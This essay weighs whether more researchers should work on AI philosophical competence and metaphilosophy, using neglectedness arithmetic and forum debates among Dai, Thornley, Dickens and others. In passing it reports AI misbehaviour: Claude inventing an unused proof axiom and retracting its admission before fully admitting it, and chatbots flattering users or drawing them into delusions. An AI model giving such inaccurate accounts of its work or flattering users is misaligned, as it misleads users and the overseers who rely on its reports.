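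3. They put philosophical questions to the AI that did best, or to a mixture of the best ones.

The argument is weakest where it moves from checkable questions to philosophical ones. Suppose two of the AIs forecast equally well, but one trusts its intuition that the engineer's learning agents matter, while the other dismisses that intuition because it complicates the theory. Their forecasting records give no reason to prefer either AI. Even if one forecast slightly better, its advantage might come from a preference for simplicity that works in physics but fails in ethics.

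Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the two kinds of question may call for different ways of reasoning, and that getting morality right may require starting with the right intuitions. He replies that the plan seems to get about as close to the right answers as anyone can, and that superintelligent AIs would at least lack some common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem. A reader of Forethought's newsletter remained sympathetic to the objection. The reply is a good reason to try the plan if there is nothing better, but it doesn't show that the answers would be reliable. The plan also can't start until superintelligent AIs exist, so it can't help with decisions people make before then.

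Companies would do part of Shulman's plan for commercial reasons, since AI that is better at forecasting and mathematics is worth money to them. They have less reason to compare how different rules of reasoning perform on ethics. The plan also needs philosophers to write and grade tests from the start, and very few people do that now.

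## Does the small effort mean that more people should join it?

A problem's neglect is a reason to work on it only if an extra person would do more good there than elsewhere. The framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness is a way to calculate this. For many inputs, the result favours work on AI philosophical competence, sometimes by a wide margin, but the margin depends on guesses about how hard the problem is. Most of the objections from Dai's critics amount to guesses that it is harder.

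### A worked example

Cotton-Barratt argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it often rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort:

benefit = a × log(people) + constant

Here *a* stands for importance times tractability. Under this rule, every doubling of a field adds the same benefit, whether it grows from 10 people to 20 or from 600 to 1,200. One more person adds 10% to a field of 10 and about 0.17% to a field of 600. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the newcomer does about 60 times as much good in the small field.

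These figures are illustrative. The 600 is McAleese's estimate for technical alignment in 2025, and the 10 is a round number within the range for the narrow count. With 2 people the advantage would be 300-fold, and with 19 about 30-fold.

The 60-fold advantage disappears if importance times tractability is 60 times lower for philosophy than for alignment. The next table gives a few combinations.

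| Importance, compared with alignment | Tractability, compared with alignment | Value of an extra person, compared with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 60 |
| A half | A tenth | 3 |
| A fifth | A twelfth | 1 |
| A tenth | A twentieth | 0.3 |

According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, two problems can differ in tractability by a factor of up to about 100 without either being unusual. A difference that large would outweigh the whole advantage.

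Under Cotton-Barratt's formula for tractability, k = p / ln(y/z), the case for joining metaphilosophy rather than technical alignment depends on how likely each is to be solved as effort grows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people will have solved metaphilosophy by the time the effort has grown a hundredfold, and a 50% chance that they will have solved technical alignment by the time that effort has grown tenfold. Then k is about 0.011 for metaphilosophy and 0.22 for alignment, a 20-fold difference, and an extra person would still do three times as much good in metaphilosophy. If the 5% were 20%, they would do twelve times as much good there. At 1.7% the two fields would be about equal, and at 1% alignment would be the better choice. Nobody knows enough about metaphilosophy to rule out any of these values.

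### Why the rule may fail in a tiny field

The logarithmic rule is a starting point for people who know very little about a problem. An EA Forum commenter gave COVID vaccines as a case where people knew more. When the pandemic began, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against the virus, so by the rule the first dollars should have been very valuable. But raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have helped substantially.

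The Global Priorities Project, an effective altruism research group, described the general case of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish such a task with fewer than 1,000 units, and the returns to work on it are not even approximately logarithmic.

Metaphilosophy may have a minimum of this kind. Suppose people need 100 person-years to absorb what philosophers have written and find a workable approach. Ten people would take ten years, and eleven would take about nine. If very advanced AI arrives in five years, neither group would be ready, so the eleventh person would have added nothing. Twenty people would finish just in time. One person's decision to join the first ten may therefore be valuable only if nine others join too.

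The obstacles that Will Aldred named in 2024 make this worse. Without an agenda, a newcomer may spend a year working out what to do, and without mentors, nobody will tell them if they spent it badly. In a field of 600 people, by contrast, a newcomer can join a team and be useful within months.

The same obstacles could make a few people unusually valuable. The commenter who gave the vaccine example added that early work is often valuable because it attracts later effort, which may restore something like logarithmic returns on average. Someone who writes a good agenda for AI philosophical competence might have a 10% chance of drawing in 20 researchers, an expected gain of two people on top of their own work. So the case for joining is much stronger for a person who can found a research programme than for one who needs to be given a task.

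The rule also doesn't account for differences in talent between people. Dai's colleague D thought the subject was too neglected but was better at intent alignment. For a particular person, a large enough difference in talent can cancel a 60-fold advantage.

### Intractability

Elliott Thornley, who later helped to organise the AI Philosophy Competition, was the philosopher who told Dai in 2025 that Anthropic already employed several philosophers on alignment. In the same exchange, in the comments on Ord's post *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Thornley explained why he had decided against working on questions like those on Dai's list.

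He wrote that working on each question requires reading and thinking deeply about at least ten papers, and probably writing something as long as a book, which few people will read. The result will likely be a best guess. Even a philosopher who becomes confident of an answer will struggle to convince other philosophers, who will raise a point he missed or will not share his most basic intuitions.

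His example is Derek Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics and metaethics. Parfit tried hard to get other philosophers to agree with him, but very few do. Thornley attributes much of this disagreement to differences in basic intuitions. Bernard Williams, another leading moral philosopher, lacked Parfit's concept of a normative reason (roughly, a consideration that counts in favour of an action regardless of what one wants), and nothing Parfit could say would give it to him.

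In some fields there are also proofs that every answer has an unwelcome implication. One is population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that each look compelling. Thornley has pointed out that the theorem still applies to someone who spreads their confidence over several moral theories, if the result is itself a ranking, and Arrhenius later proved versions that assume less about what a ranking is. An AI that gave some weight to every moral view would therefore still have to accept an implication that many people reject.

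A reader of the exchange drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that AI development should slow down because problems this hard won't otherwise be solved in time. Thornley agreed that the problems are very important. He would accept their difficulty as a further reason for delay if he thought solving them before transformative AI would greatly improve the future. He is less worried because he expects AI systems to help with them later.

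Dai conceded in turn that many problems on his list are very hard and probably not the best use of one more person's time. When he wrote the list in 2019, he still hoped that a large share of philosophers would join a civilisation-wide effort with enough money and time, so he aimed to include everything relevant and did not try to set priorities.

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, was even more pessimistic. He considered problems that would remain after technical alignment, including AI welfare and moral error. He noted that comparable philosophical problems have seen very little progress in 300 years, and he did not expect meaningful progress in the next ten years. There are several such problems, and getting even one wrong could be catastrophic. If there were five, each with an independent 20% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving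 all five in time would be about 0.03%.

That arithmetic counts against working on any single problem from the list. It is more favorable to metaphilosophy, since a sound method for philosophical questions would raise the chances of solving all of them. The history of ethics is also weaker evidence about AI philosophical competence than about ethics. Parfit needed to persuade Williams, whereas a researcher who trains a model to notice when a critique has misread an argument needs only to show that the model now misses such misreadings less often. The Conceptual Reasoning Index suggests that such progress is possible. Intractability is a strong objection to trying to solve ethics before advanced AI arrives, a fairly strong objection to trying to solve metaphilosophy, and a weak objection to improving AI reasoning.

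### Deferral

Thornley thinks aligned AI will probably be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. Such an assistant could map a debate by listing the possible views, explaining why they exclude one another and why there are no others, and giving the most serious objections to each, the replies, the objections to the replies, and so on. He thinks philosophy has been slow because a human philosopher needs a lifetime to fill in one small part of this map, and later philosophers can't trust even that part because people make mistakes and checking philosophy takes nearly as long as writing it.

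Dai answered that the tree of arguments grows exponentially and that nobody knows how deep or wide it must be to settle a question. If every argument has five serious replies, a debate ten replies deep contains about 12 million arguments. Reading a hundred a day would take more than 300 years. An AI assistant therefore needs philosophical judgement to choose which branches to explore and which to show its user. Users short of time will be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion as well.

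The exponential figure overstates the difficulty, because many objections are variants of a few basic ones and an assistant could merge them. But deciding whether two objections are equivalent also requires judgement.

The example of Parfit also counts against deferral. Parfit and Williams were experts who knew each other's arguments, and by Thornley's own account they disagreed because their intuitions differed. A perfect map would have shown them exactly where they disagreed but would not have resolved the disagreement. Dai made a similar point about philosophers who read the same literature and reach different conclusions.

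Current models may not be ready for map-making either. Thornley reported that language models were surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, including following arguments, seeing what a view implies and finding counterexamples. In one proof about population ethics, Claude introduced an axiom that the proof never used. It partly admitted this, retracted the admission and then admitted it fully. Thornley suspects that models' training data contains a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning but not much bad mathematics. The weakness may not last if models keep getting better at judging arguments.

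A commenter called calebp told Dickens that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem people can, and that very powerful systems will be better at philosophy than today's humans almost by definition. Dickens worries that the answers will come too late, because he expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research. If so, AI systems would build their far more powerful successors before anyone had the philosophical answers. Those answers would also have to change what people do. Factory farming continues even though, he believes, nearly all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong.

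Another difficulty is who would give corrigible AI its orders. One reader of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* thought that such AI would let people postpone most philosophical problems, but saw that the public could press its owners to replace right answers with wrong ones. The reader proposed developing a test of philosophical competence, searching the whole world for talent, and letting the winners think in isolation from public pressure. The test would be valid if it ranked philosophers in the same order as outside assessors did. But those assessors would already need to recognise good philosophy, so people would face a problem in metaphilosophy at the start of a plan meant to postpone it.

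Another forum user defended handing philosophical questions to AI, arguing that the people who would otherwise decide them are much worse at philosophy than the best philosophers, and probably worse than Claude. Dai replied that AI systems could give very different answers to different people, and asked whether anyone knew what Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy.

Deferral is a good reason to leave population ethics for later, but not AI philosophical competence, because the plan works only if the assistants are good at philosophy when people turn to them. Anyone who relies on deferral should want more people doing the research covered by the narrow count, unless they are confident that companies will make the assistants competent anyway.

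### Urgency

Connor Leahy wrote in 2023 that humanity would have to survive the next five years before it could solve metaphilosophy. He also thought that the worst futures mostly come from trying to maximise the good, and that people could avoid most of them without metaphilosophy by holding ordinary decent values and settling for "good enough".

In the framework, pessimism about survival lowers the importance of this research. Better philosophy helps only if people survive to use it, so someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of survival should value it at a tenth of what it would be worth if survival were certain. That cuts the illustrative advantage from 60 to 6, which weakens the case but doesn't refute it unless tractability is low too.

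Dai replied that everyone dying isn't the worst that could happen. He was personally a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI aligned only in a narrow technical sense, though he was less sure that this ranking was right from an impartial point of view. He has since added that many chances to improve the future exist only during the transition to advanced AI, some of them early, and will be lost for good if people aren't ready for them. Under *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, a reader made the related point that some kinds of progress have deadlines, even in fields that nobody needs to complete.

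Some early decisions can't be undone. If two rival states each commit to war unless the other yields, neither can reconsider. If the engineer's learning agents can suffer, a better theory of consciousness ten years later will not help the million copies she has already trained. Other questions, such as how to compare infinite amounts of value, can wait. The reply to urgency therefore supports work on the few questions that people will have to answer early, and on the competence of the systems they will consult, more than it supports philosophy in general.

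A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* made a bolder version of the objection, arguing that if researchers manage to give an autonomous superintelligence adequate values, it will probably solve the remaining problems itself. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" both for building an AI that works out ethics and then behaves ethically and for building one that does what people want. He said approximately nobody was working on the first, and the second would not solve the remaining problems. Another commenter proposed Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now has his own company, as an exception, because he has said he wants AI that cares about all sentient life. Dickens was glad to hear it but wasn't sure that Sutskever was working toward it.

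### Incoherence

Leahy also suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, in which case "metaphilosophy" may not refer to anything. Dai accepted this as a definite possibility and wished that more people would study it.

Another commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued that the objection would make the work urgent. A clever enough AI may be able to find a fact when asked. But if there are several ways of doing philosophy and none is correct, there is no fact to find, and people have to choose which way they endorse. They need to do so before they hand important questions to systems smarter than themselves, and mainstream research on intent alignment does not cover this. Leahy thought this a reasonable position. He expected the best route to be better global coordination and collective reasoning, which again required more time.

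One could still try to delegate by asking the AI which approach people would endorse after long reflection. But the answer depends on how they reflect, for instance whom they talk with and for how long, and somebody has to choose that too. A commenter in the same thread observed that anyone who proposes a process of reflection for designing a utopia is already proposing a utopia, because they are claiming that the world would be better if that process shaped it.

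If the objection is right, it changes what an extra person should do. One reader suggested to Dai that he might be mistaking indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning for uncertainty about a question that has an answer. The two can feel the same. Research reduces uncertainty, but it may not resolve indecision, which ends when someone makes a choice. If researchers expected the choice to be arbitrary, the field would need fewer people looking for the true method and more people designing fair procedures for choosing one, which is close to what Forethought already does.

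### Scope

The critic who expected philosophy and politics together to secure 80–90% of the future's value thought the rest was either impossible to get or would need superintelligence. He put much of his hope in trade between people with different values. For example, a group that cares only about its own region of space could agree to ban the torture of digital minds everywhere, in return for more territory. He concluded that people should focus on politics if alignment turns out to be hard, and mix politics with philosophy if it is easy.

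Taken at face value, his estimate gives philosophy a tenth to a fifth of the importance it would have if everything depended on it, which reduces the 60-fold advantage to between 6-fold and 12-fold. Such discounts multiply, so someone who accepts a tenth of the importance and also a twentieth of the tractability gets 0.3, and should work on alignment instead.

The other side replied that AI safety needs a portfolio of approaches. The 80–90% estimate comes from the very judgement metaphilosophy is meant to examine, and a hedge is most useful if that judgement is badly wrong.

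However, the argument for a portfolio shows only that the number of people should not be zero. The narrow count is already above one FTE, so the argument supports keeping the existing effort better than it supports expanding it. It is stronger for metaphilosophy in the strict sense, as opposed to testing and training models, because that effort may still amount to little more than Dai and a doctoral student.

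### False confidence

More effort could also do harm. In 2024, Dai worried that partial progress would lead people to trust AI more than its real improvement justified.

A made-up case shows when he would be right. Suppose that people judge difficult moral questions correctly half the time, and that an AI which is right 30% of the time decides 5% of these questions for them. They then get 51% of the questions wrong. Researchers raise the AI's accuracy to 40%, and its answers now sound so impressive that people let it decide half of the questions. The share of wrong answers rises to 55%. If the researchers had reached 60% accuracy and the AI still decided half of the questions, the share would have fallen to 45%. Partial progress does damage here because people's trust in the AI grows faster than its competence while it is still less accurate than they are.

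Once an AI is better than the people who would otherwise decide, trusting it more usually helps, even if it is far from reliable. An exception is when one widely used model repeats the same mistake everywhere, because then nobody is left who disagrees and might notice the mistake.

Dai has since described a worse possibility, in which AI slows philosophy down in absolute terms. AI systems may become better at producing plausible arguments, or at persuading users that their own bad ideas are good, than at making real progress. He points to reports of chatbots flattering users, and of users drawn into delusions, as early signs.

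This doesn't rule out trying to improve AI's philosophical reasoning. One reader of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* gave a general reply to worries of this type, expressing suspicion of arguments that people should avoid a good change because others will respond to it badly. The reader also mentioned, without necessarily endorsing it, the option of working on the bad response instead. Here that would mean publishing a model's failures along with its scores, and testing whether users trust it more than they should. A newcomer who finds a class of questions on which the best models are confidently wrong both adds to competence and reduces misplaced trust.

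### Three uses of extra effort

People who want to help can try to solve the philosophical problems, make them visible to decision-makers, or buy time by slowing AI development.

Trying to solve the problems has the largest possible payoff and, for the reasons Thornley gave, probably the smallest chance of success. Companies would also have to adopt a solution, which Dickens expected to be difficult, especially if an AI that is good at philosophy required a very different kind of training. Dai thinks that companies are unlikely to adopt a solution if their leaders do not see why the problem is important, so he ranks making a problem visible above attacking it directly. He says that succeeding in making it visible is almost as good as solving it.

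Dai hopes that leaders who see the problems will hold back. Thornley thinks they might well press on even with today's technical alignment problems unsolved, and expects the main benefit to come later, when people use AI to work on philosophy. Another sceptic recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai also wrote in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, after listing the problems he had tried to publicise, that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about making all of them visible to the relevant people, even with the greatest plausible effort.

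This work suits a small field better than direct research does, since one person with a clear example can change what a company's staff discuss without waiting for others to join. A reader suggested that someone could do it from inside Anthropic, and Dai said he hoped Joe Carlsmith would. Explaining a problem and solving it also overlap more than Dai's ranking implies. Another reader noted that working on a solution is often a good way to clarify a problem people only half understand. For example, a test that shows a model excusing cruelty because of a bad argument both explains the problem and helps solve it.

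Dickens favours buying time, though he openly doubts whether a pause is achievable and whether it would help. He thinks the case for a pause is stronger for these problems than for alignment in one respect, because companies are at least trying to solve alignment. But it is weaker in another, because most people do not care about subjects such as AI welfare and might not use the extra years to study them.

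One commenter was willing to give some help to a campaign for a pause but called it a "lost cause". The commenter had thought since the early 1990s that a pause long enough to be useful was infeasible, and expected at most a "speed bump". Another pointed out that some of the problems have gone unsolved for centuries, so a decade or two might not be enough.

Supporters of a pause also disagree about its timing. One forum user estimated that a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good if it came when AI could already help with the research. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. He argued that an early pause could create the institutions for a later one, and that researchers could use it to make AI better at philosophy. He fears that without an early pause, the later one will begin with systems that speed up coding, science and the manipulation of people much more than they speed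 up philosophy.

A pause would achieve little without people to use the extra time. Ten people working through a ten-year pause would put in 100 person-years, as much as 600 alignment researchers put in every two months. So a campaign for a pause and a larger field each make the other more valuable. Which one a person should join may depend mostly on what they can do. A researcher studying the concentration of power told Dickens that he wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, while he had at least some idea of how to reduce the problem he was studying.

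When asked what he would do if there were no pause, Dai said he had come to think that people are as bad at high-level strategy as at philosophy, and that AI's strategic competence might therefore matter more than its philosophical competence. That view would shift some of the effort away from philosophy. A funder with a trustworthy AI strategic adviser could first ask it which questions to ask. The remaining problem would be getting leaders to consult such a system and believe it, since they might not think to do so themselves.
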